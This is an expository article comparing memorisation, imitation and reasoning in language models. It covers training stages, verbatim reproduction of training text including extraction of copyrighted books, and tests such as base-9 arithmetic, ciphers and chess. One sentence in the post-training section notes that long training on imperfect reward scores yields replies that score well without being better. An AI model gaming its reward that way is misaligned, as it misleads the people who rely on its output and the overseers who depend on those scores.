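# Memorisation and imitation in language model replies, compared with how people understand conversation

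## How does a language model produce a reply?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Because a model learns from text that people wrote, a fluent reply doesn't show how the model produced it. The model may have repeated a stored passage, imitated the way a knowledgeable person sounds, or worked out the answer afresh. People also do all three in conversation, which makes the two worth comparing in detail.

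### From question to answer, one token at a time

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked a model from the company Cohere to calculate (7 − 4) × 7 step by step. In its reply, the model worked out the parentheses first, getting 3, then multiplied 3 by 7 to get 21.

Before a model receives a user's question, the software around it inserts the question into a template. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows one used by the Chinese company DeepSeek: a few sentences describing a conversation between a user and an assistant, then the question, then a label that opens the assistant's turn. The text ends there, and the model continues the unfinished transcript, which the user sees as an answer.

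The software then cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The network takes in the sequence and computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The temperature, T, controls how random the choice of token is. When T is near zero, the program picks the most probable token every time, and raising T makes it pick less probable tokens more often. The program draws one token from the probability distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the turn.

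So the same question can lead to different replies on different days. Each token, once chosen, also becomes input for the ones after it. When the Cohere model had to produce the result of 3 × 7, the 3 was already in the text, so the network did not have to get from (7 − 4) × 7 to 21 in one step.

### What pretraining rewards

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model works through existing text and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that actually follows. Training adjusts the network's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make this sum as small as possible:

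L = − Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t and the bar means "given". The loss is high when the model is confidently wrong. It is about 0.01 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Giving a high probability to the text that comes next lowers the loss, however the model arrived at that probability. When the same software licence appears thousands of times in the training data, storing it word for word is a good way to lower the loss. Storing the fact that Paris is the capital of France lowers it across many differently worded sentences. A model that has learned the chatty style of food blog openings can predict much of a new one without any information about the dish. People can write down far more sums than any network could store, so a general method of addition lowers the loss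 more than a list of answers.

There is only weak evidence that storing and generalising are rivals. *Reason to Rote* (2025), a study of memorisation in reasoning tasks, cites a line of work, going back to Vitaly Feldman in 2020, which argues that good generalisation requires memorisation when many cases are rare. If a fact occurs once or twice and no rule covers it, a model can get it right only by storing it. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) tested the relation directly on eight models. They first drilled the models on pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, then trained them on a small set of prompts that gave the connection a meaning. The models could then use the memorised pairs when given the meaningful prompts.

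Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released all the training data and intermediate versions. The larger model, with 32 billion weights, was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then trained on a further 100 billion selected for mathematics, code and question answering. The team deliberately included instructions and worked chains of reasoning in this second set. Such a model has therefore been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before anyone trains it as an assistant.

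### From text predictor to assistant

A model that has only been pretrained may continue a question with more questions, like those on a worksheet. Post-training teaches it to answer instead. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo model, post-training took about nine days, while everything before it took 47.

It usually starts with example dialogues. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model trained on, defines this step as learning from pairs of prompt and response with the same next-token loss as before. This is literal imitation, though the text need not come from a person. Ettinger and colleagues used about 2.25 million examples for the reasoning version of their larger model, and other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the responses. The team had to filter out responses that contained another model's name, and added 290 prompts about Olmo's own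 identity.

The language model is next trained on ratings of replies. In the classic version, people compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce replies that score well. A newer method trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a reward model. Models have also begun to replace people as judges. DeepSeek used one of its earlier models to judge the 66,000 pairs of replies on which it based its measure of helpfulness. Because a reward model's scores are imperfect, training on them for too long can produce replies that score well without being better. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage.

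The last ingredient is reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and it works differently. DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to this stage, with no example dialogues in between. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A simple program checked whether the final answer was right (for code, whether it passed a set of tests) and whether the attempt kept to the required layout. Each attempt i, with reward r_i, then received a value relative to its group:

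A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and, leaving layout aside, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all 16 are right, their rewards are the same, so training has no difference to learn from. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an account of the energy that went into Olmo 3, reports that the team therefore threw out prompts the model already solved too often.

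This training has no target text, unlike training on example dialogues, which fix every token of the target. The model trains on its own attempts, which are checked only for their final result, not for whether they resemble what a person would have written. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over this training, and its attempts grew longer, with more checking and backtracking.

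A model's attempts can include a good solution only if pretraining has made the solution's steps probable enough to occur. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when test questions have leaked into earlier training data, meaningless rewards can raise the score as much as correct ones, which suggests that the training is then drawing out answers the model had already stored. They removed overlapping questions from one of their training sets so that others could study the effect without this confusion.

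Reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The first was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. These models generate text in the same loop as other language models, and the chain consists of ordinary tokens, usually in a marked block before the answer. Companies mostly keep their training methods secret. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) listed four reasoning models, and only DeepSeek-R1 came with details of how it was made. Olmo 3 is openly documented, and its documentation shows what each training stage contributes.

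| Test (score in %) | After example dialogues | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning, 750 steps | After reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

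In these figures from Ettinger and colleagues, imitating worked solutions already brought the model to 66.2% on hard mathematics, so imitation can produce much of what looks like reasoning (though DeepSeek-R1, which wrote some of those solutions, had itself been trained with reinforcement learning). But the later gains came in tasks where the model can work towards an answer or check it against a rule. Factual recall did not improve, since more practice at deriving answers does not add missing facts to the weights. It ended slightly lower than it began, by more than the variation between repeated runs.

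### Four things that "memorised" can mean

The sum (7 − 4) × 7 is enough to separate four claims that often hide behind one word.

A model might have stored a passage from its training text. In that case, the text includes a worksheet with this exact line, and the model reproduces the line with the answer printed after it. Researchers test for this by giving the model the start of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest token for token. Memorisation is not always exact copying, though. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work showing that models also piece passages together from overlapping near-copies.

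The model might have stored the fact that 3 × 7 is 21, which isn't tied to any particular sentence and can be used in new ones. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with articles about invented events, so that no model could already have been trained on the facts. Models often learned a fact without being able to recite any document that contained it. Bare lists of the facts helped models least in answering questions, and varied articles helped more.

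The model could also have stored a solution pattern in which it subtracts the second number from the first and multiplies the result by the third. This pattern also gives the right answer for (9 − 2) × 5. But it fails without the parentheses, because 7 − 4 × 7 is −21 and a model using the pattern still returns 21.

The model may instead have learned a general procedure, the order of operations, from many examples, and can apply it to expressions that none of them contained. It has "memorised" this procedure only in the sense that a schoolchild has memorised how to do long division.

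Ruis and colleagues looked for evidence of this difference in the training text. For 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions, they estimated how strongly each document in a sample of five million pretraining documents had raised or lowered the probability of the model's reply. For factual questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for a model with 7 billion weights and in 30% for one with 35 billion. For mathematical questions, the answer almost never appeared in those documents, even when it occurred elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents often showed how to solve that kind of problem, and a document that helped with one slope calculation tended to help with another that used different numbers. The models therefore seem to have relied much more on learned procedures than on stored answers for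 the mathematical questions. But the method is an approximation, the sample was a small part of the training text, and the researchers chose simple tasks that the models could already do reliably.

In practice the four overlap. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited a 7-billion-weight model, removing components of its weights that recitation relies on heavily but that matter little for text on average. The edited model kept only 3–16% of its ability to recite memorised passages, but 66–74% of its performance on mathematics, 74–86% on factual questions without a source to consult, and 95–106% on logical reasoning. In one word problem about sheep, it went through the same steps as before and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised sums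 or whether exact calculation needs narrow, specialised machinery. Either way, a single line of working can combine a general procedure with something close to a looked-up fact.

### Recall, imitation and reasoning

Recall means answering from a stored passage, fact or solution without deriving the answer. Reasoning means deriving the answer through steps that would still work if the particulars changed. Imitation can accompany either, because it means reproducing the form, tone and typical content of what people write in a situation, whether or not the knowledge behind it is present. Kirchenbauer and colleagues have a category for the simplest case, in which a model reproduces the formatting and favourite phrases of its training text with different content.

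A language model that has stored the answer to (7 − 4) × 7, one that has learned what worked solutions look like, and one that can carry out the steps can all produce exactly the same reply. Their results differ for (83 − 46) × 29. The model that has only stored the old answer has no stored answer to this problem. The model that has only learned what worked solutions look like still produces a tidy layout, with the parentheses first and a plausible four-digit number at the end. The model that can carry out the steps gets 37 × 29 = 1,073. The second and third replies look equally competent to a reader who doesn't check the arithmetic.

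A father asked the original question at the kitchen table knows that it comes from his daughter's homework, that she ignored the parentheses yesterday, and that telling her "21" will do her little good, so he may well ask her what she would do first. He may also know the times table by heart and use the same phrase his own teacher used. But he has a conversational partner, a purpose and memories of experiences they shared, some of which each knows the other remembers (psychologists of language call this common ground). A chatbot has the text of the conversation, any notes its software has kept from earlier ones, and weights that are typically also used in many other users' conversations. Anything that takes the place of a partner, a purpose or a shared past has to come from these.

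## How much of what a model writes is copied from its training text?

A model that can reproduce a passage may still almost never do so when someone asks it for a letter or a recipe. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) treats the capability to reproduce training text and the propensity to do so as separate quantities. Researchers measure capability by prompting a model with text they know it trained on. They measure propensity by giving it ordinary requests and searching a very large collection of text for pieces of its replies.

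### Testing for a stored passage

In the standard test of whether a model can reproduce its training text, researchers give it the start of a passage from that text (the prefix) and check whether it continues with the exact words that follow (the suffix). *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) counts a suffix as extractable if the model produces it while always choosing the most probable next token. For example, if the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with those digits, they are extractable.

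This test gives a yes or a no. But a chatbot that draws its tokens at random may reproduce a stored passage on one attempt and not on the next. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore computed how probable the exact suffix is. For 50 tokens, this is the product of 50 probabilities:

p(suffix | prefix) = p(x_1 | prefix) × p(x_2 | prefix, x_1) × … × p(x_50 | prefix, x_1, …, x_49)

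The probability that a model reproduces a 50-token continuation exactly is the product of the probabilities it gives each token. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the model reproduces the continuation in about three attempts out of five. At 0.9 per token, it does so in about one attempt in 200, and at 0.5, about one in a quadrillion. Ordinary prose can continue in many ways, so a long exact continuation has a tiny probability unless something makes nearly every token predictable. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if its 50-token suffix had a probability of at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. One pass of the network over the known passage gives all 50 probabilities, so they didn't have to generate text repeatedly to measure this.

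A very good predictor might conceivably reach such probabilities without having stored the text. The team checked this by running the procedure on books published after the models' training ended. In one novel from 2025, none of about 62,000 suffixes had a probability of even one in a quadrillion, apart from those in the copyright notice and popular quotations. The team also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The procedure detected only famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which probably appeared elsewhere in Phi 4's training text.

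### Most books are not in the weights, but some are

For their main experiment, Cooper and colleagues took 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several companies have used for training. They drew half at random and chose the rest, which included popular books, obscure ones, and books by writers who were suing Meta. They moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time and measured the probability each model assigned to the second half of the window given the first. They tested 14 models whose weights are public, always using versions that simply continue text rather than versions trained as chatbots.

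Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly drawn Books3 passages, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table gives the share of each book's characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability is above the stated threshold. All three models trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
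|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

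So a book's presence in the training text is a weak predictor of whether a model can recite it. The model's size alone doesn't determine this either. At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models of similar size had memorised about 4% and 6%.

Reciting a whole book is much harder than completing 50 tokens at a time from prefixes taken from the real text. Cooper and colleagues tried the harder task with *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a few tokens from the first line and then fed it only its own output, apart from chapter headings, which the program inserted wherever the model would have stopped. Using a search method that looks for the most probable continuation, they produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They call this an extreme case that doesn't represent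 most of the books they tested.

### What makes a passage stick

Carlini and colleagues had already found the main patterns in 2022, in much smaller models. They used the GPT-Neo family, which has models of 125 million to 6 billion weights, because it was trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of text. For most of their tests they oversampled repeated passages, so the percentages show trends rather than typical rates.

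Memorisation grew with the logarithm of model size, of the number of copies of a passage in the training text, and of prefix length. A model ten times larger completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. The models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times, but did so far more often for passages with hundreds of copies. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of prefix and 65% when given 450. Cooper and colleagues later saw the same effect of prefix length in Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, where the share that Llama 3.1 70B could complete rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token ones. A test with short prefixes can therefore miss much of what a model has memorised.

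Better guessing by larger models could explain only a small part of this result. Carlini and colleagues gave the same passages to GPT-2, an older model family trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of comparable size completed 40%.

There is also evidence that repetition causes memorisation. Gan and colleagues describe work in which researchers removed duplicate passages from the training text, retrained the models, and found a much lower risk that private text would leak. Repetition probably helps explain why models memorise *Harry Potter* but not *Sandman Slim*, since people quote and repost popular books all over the web.

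### How much fits into the weights

Prefix tests find particular passages. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the total amount a model can store. They argue that a correct continuation does not prove storage, because a model that correctly answers "What is 2^100?" may have calculated the answer. They therefore define how much of a text a model has memorised as the number of bits saved by compressing the text with the model's help rather than with general knowledge of such texts alone. A text to which a model gives the probability p takes −log2 p bits.

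One study trained small models on random strings to rule out the effect of general knowledge. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried log2 2,048 = 11 bits and the whole string carried 704. Because the tokens were unrelated, a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. If a string can be encoded in only 100 bits with the help of the trained model, the model has memorised the other 604.

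As the team trained models on more strings, the total number of bits memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight (parameter). This limit was fairly steady across models with 100,000 to 20 million weights. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorisation.

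If the same figure holds for a model with 8 billion weights, the model can store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits for each token. Real text is much easier to compress than random strings, but not by a factor of thousands, so such a model can hold only a very small part of its training text word for word.

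The team's experiments with real text support the same conclusion. They trained models on web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. Once the training set was large enough, the models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never trained on. The passages they still completed were ones they could predict without having memorised them. This fits the earlier finding that most of what a large model can recite appeared many times in its training text.

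Morris and colleagues also conclude that models memorise until they are full and only then begin to generalise. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) dispute that order in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*. They trained tiny models on an invented language with 60 words in six categories and two sentence patterns. A model that knows the grammar perfectly, but no particular sentence, needs 20.9 bits to encode each sentence. Anything lower requires memory of individual sentences. Early in training, the number of bits needed fell towards 20.9 for both familiar sentences and new grammatical ones. Later, in the larger models, it fell below 20.9 for familiar sentences and rose for new ones. Here generalisation came first and memorisation later damaged it. But both teams used models far smaller than any chatbot, and Wang and colleagues trained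 theirs on the same small set of sentences for up to a million steps, so the order in a full-sized model is still unknown.

### Why rare facts need storing

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why storing something that occurred only once in the training text can help a model, even though it has so little room per token.

His argument concerns programs that assign labels to examples. A program might, for instance, learn to name birds from n photographs. A few species fill most of the collection, and a long tail of others appear once each. Some of these make up roughly one in n of all the birds the program will be shown, so memorising their names will help it label later photographs. Others are so rare that they will almost never appear again. The program cannot tell from a single photograph which kind it has seen. If it doesn't memorise examples that appear only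 once, it loses the useful ones along with the useless, and a long tail contains many useful ones.

Feldman counts a label as memorised when the program gets an example right after training on it but would probably get it wrong if that one example had been missing. He then derives a lower bound on the error:

error ≥ best possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the program gets wrong)

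The factor τ depends on how long the tail is. If there are 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds of item, where the i-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i, then τ is about 0.47/50,000 and about 17% of the examples occur only once. A program that fails to fit the examples that occur only once loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

A minor poet's birthplace is much like the bird photographed once. But the theorem is about labels, so it explains why a model would store the birthplace, not why it would store the sentence that mentioned it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that stored rare cases can also help a model handle new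 combinations of them.

### What chatbots copy when nobody asks them to

The most detailed evidence on ordinary use comes from Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*. They gave chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 everyday prompts covering 15 tasks, including short stories, satire, recommendation letters, film reviews, tutorials and encyclopedia articles. Because the companies keep their training text secret, the researchers compared the replies with 10 terabytes of public web text from before April 2022 instead. For each reply, they calculated the share of characters in strings of at least 50 characters (roughly eight or nine words) that also appeared in the web text. They excluded anything the chatbot could have copied from the prompt.

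On average, this share ranged from about 7% for Gemini to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. Nearly 73,000 real conversations with older chatbots gave similar figures. The share depended more on the kind of writing than on which company made the model. Expository writing overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as creative writing, and encyclopedia articles averaged over 27%. Half of the short stories contained no match.

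Most of the matches were short. About 2.5% of replies contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article on black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code in a tutorial on setting up a web server. Code was common among the longest matches, even though none of the tasks asked for it directly.

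The 50-character matches behind the figures of 7 to 15% include both memorised rare text and clichés. For example, GPT-4o wrote "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", a string that appears on only a handful of web pages, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse", which anyone might write.

Aerni and colleagues tried to separate memorisation from imitation by asking models for news articles about real events from before and after each model's training cutoff. A model can't have stored reports of events after its cutoff, so matches in articles about those events come from older reports or from the way news stories generally sound. The overlap was almost twice as high for events before the cutoff. This estimate is rough because each group had only 20 prompts, but it suggests that imitation of the genre could account for about half of the overlap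 in articles on known events, and memory of the actual coverage for much of the rest.

For comparison with people, the team collected 1,000 short stories and 1,000 explanations from Reddit, and 4,388 film reviews from the film site IMDb, all posted after the chatbots' cutoffs. The median human text had an overlap of zero in all three groups. For chatbots the median was as high as 7.5%, depending on the model and the task. (People have plenty of stock phrases too, but many are shorter than 50 characters.)

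The film reviews were an exception. Their median was also zero, but a small number of plagiarists had pushed their average above 7%. The team checked by hand the 135 reviews that overlapped with the web by at least 80%, and found that 101 had copied older IMDb reviews and another 21 had copied reviews from other sites. The longest copied passages in this part of the study came from people.

Much of the chatbots' overlap was also avoidable. When the team told the models to write something that nobody could find online, Llama 3.1's average overlap fell from about 16% to about 6%. The models could evidently word things differently but used familiar wordings by default. Even with this instruction, some replies contained copied strings of 600 to 700 characters.

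The companies have since replaced all of these chatbots, and outsiders can't search the training text of the new ones. Some later studies use open models, whose actual training text can be searched. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* cites work from 2025 that prompted such models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the tokens the models generated belonged to copied stretches of at least 50 tokens. That is far below the earlier 7 to 15%, but the copied stretches had to be several times longer, and the models and prompts were different. The same paper cites a 2024 finding that at shorter lengths, from five tokens upwards, text by language models contains fewer new sequences than text by people. Chatbots seem to rarely copy long passages but to reuse short and medium-length strings more than people do.

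### Tracing a reply to its sources

For open models, readers can now look up phrases from a reply in the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that matches a model's output to passages in trillions of tokens of training text. It uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows it. To find a phrase, the program checks whether it comes before or after the middle of the list, then repeats the search in that half. With 5.5 trillion positions, the size of Olmo 3's main training set, this takes about 42 steps. The tool picks out the longest stretches of a reply that occur word for word in the training text and ranks the documents that contain them.

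A match between a model's output and a training document shows that the document contained those words, but not that the model learned them from it. A famous quotation, for example, may appear on thousands of pages. A model may even complete a passage word for word when its training text did not contain that passage (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, 2025).

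Small changes to copied text can hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code in which some variables had been renamed. Each new name interrupts the match between the code and its source. Renaming hardly mattered for snippets of seven tokens, because few of them contained a renamed variable. With snippets of more than 15 tokens, only short fragments still matched, and many unrelated documents shared them, so the true source dropped down the ranking. On these longer snippets, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a 100-point measure of how high the right document ranked.

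Prose has the same problem, since a paraphrase can repeat everything in an article without sharing a 50-character string with it. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) therefore compares texts by meaning. It tested two families of small open models, SmolLM and SmolLM2, on 1,210 human-written documents. When the models continued a document from its first 1,000 tokens, SmolLM's text was about as close to existing text as the human baseline, and SmolLM2's was slightly closer. Without any context, their output was less original, especially when short. By this measure, small models continuing a human text differ much less from people than the chatbots did in the string search.

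Comparing meanings still doesn't show how a model found an answer. A model that has stored the result of (7 − 4) × 7 replies "21", which is far too short for any of these searches. They also miss a stored solution that the model reuses with other names and numbers, because every sentence of the reply can be new.

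## Do models solve problems or recall solutions?

When searching the training text is not enough, researchers study how models behave. They change problems that a model can solve so that a remembered answer no longer helps, try to keep them equally hard, and measure how much the model's accuracy drops.

### The same problem in an unfamiliar form

Addition in base 9 is a good example. In ordinary base 10 numbers, the 2 in 27 stands for two tens, but in base 9 it stands for two nines. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, you add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over. You write down 3, carry 1, and add 2 + 3 + 1 to get 6. The answer is 63, whereas in base 10 it would be 62. The steps are the same except that you carry at nine instead of ten, but people write far more sums in base 10. A model that can follow the general procedure should do nearly as well in both bases, while one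 that relies on memorised sums will tend to answer 62.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and other models of the time on altered versions of eleven tasks, including arithmetic, programming and chess. The models could do some of the altered tasks, but much less reliably than the usual versions. To check that a model had understood the new rule, the team also asked simple control questions, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (it's 20).

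The weak point is the assumption that both versions are equally difficult. Someone who has added in base 10 since childhood will also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9, but that doesn't mean she can't add. A partial drop in performance shows that a model benefits from practice with the usual version. Only a near-total collapse, or a run of answers like 62, would suggest that the model has no general procedure.

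Some later models, trained with reinforcement learning, still fell back on what they had memorised. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two small models questions whose premises contradicted known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-weight model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-weight one. In *Semantic Deception* (2025), OpenAI's o3, a much larger reasoning model, correctly worked out that a disguised question asked for 34,825 + 6,071, but answered 9,496 instead of 40,896. That is only one sum, and neither result is much evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

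A smaller change is to keep the rules and replace only the names and numbers. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a public set of school word problems, into templates and generated 50 variants from each. A problem about Anna's 12 apples might become one about Omar's 17. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that accuracy fell consistently across 25 models, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

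That conclusion has not held up well. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the same models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. A model that struggles with one variant of a question tends to struggle with the rest, so fifty variants can't be counted as fifty independent questions. A hundred original questions is also a small sample. A model that gets 85 of them right could easily score three or four points higher or lower on another hundred.

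The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed otherwise. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, the effect stopped being significant in half of the remaining cases. They then tried four other ways of presenting the task, two of which had the model write a short program and leave the arithmetic to a computer. Five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop in any of the four. Still, eight out of 20 is well above the one expected by chance, so some of these models probably depended on familiar wording or easy numbers. The retest covered only models from the original study, so it doesn't show how newer ones would do.

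Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant details to some questions, which lowered accuracy more than changing the numbers did. This test measures a model's susceptibility to distraction at least as much as its memorisation.

### The pull of a probable answer

A model may be more likely to solve an unfamiliar problem if the answer sounds familiar. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "The cat sat" becomes "Gur png fng". They compared messages that were likely, fairly likely and unlikely as English sentences, and checked that the coded versions were about equally probable as text. Although the decoding method is the same for every message, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely messages but only 13% of the unlikely ones.

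A standard formula shows how this can happen. When a system isn't sure how to read a code, its best guess combines how well a message fits the code with how common such a message is:

p(message | code) ∝ p(code | message) × p(message)

If the system decodes reliably, the first factor on the right determines the answer. If it decodes poorly, the second factor does, and the odd message "The cat sit" comes out as "The cat sat". In a test designed to provoke this kind of error, McCoy and colleagues found that both models produced the more regular version more often than the correct one. People reading bad handwriting also favour the more likely wording, which usually helps them.

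OpenAI's o1 gave researchers their first chance to test whether training for reasoning would remove the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early version of o1 decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. It did almost as well on the least likely messages as GPT-4 had done on the most likely, but the gap between the two groups remained. The effect appeared in all four tasks tested, and o1 also tended to generate more tokens before answering when the right answer was improbable.

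Earlier models also did much worse on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. This related weakness had nearly disappeared in o1, which scored 100% on the common version of the acronym task and 99.9% on the rare one. The difference returned when the tasks got harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the bias towards probable text enters when the model writes its chain of reasoning, when it selects one chain from several, or both.

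### Chess, from book openings to random boards

Most of these tests compare one familiar version with one unfamiliar version. Chess allows finer steps in familiarity while the rules stay the same. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, built three sets of 500 positions. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of over 2.7 million games by strong players. For the intermediate set, a program played ten random legal moves for each side and kept the position only if it was absent from the database. For the unfamiliar set, the program put the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares, producing positions that would almost never arise in a real game.

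Each model received the position as a line of text and had to recommend one move. The table gives the share of illegal moves, based on the answers that named the start and target squares.

| Model | Familiar openings (%) | After random moves (%) | Randomly placed pieces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8 | 82.4 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 28.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
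| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, both at their lowest reasoning settings, showed the same pattern. In familiar positions they made illegal moves 0.2% and 2.2% of the time, and on random boards 51.6% and 72.0%. (Claude's figure includes many answers that ran into a length limit. Without those it is 54.3%.)

Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence that models fail to generalise. A bishop moves the same way on every board, even if a strong move may be harder to find on an unfamiliar one. They cite an experiment in which expert and novice players had to detect checks on a board that showed the pieces as letters instead of the usual symbols. The players became slower, but their error rate stayed below 1%. That task was much simpler, though, and nobody has yet tested people on the random boards that Pleiss and colleagues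 used.

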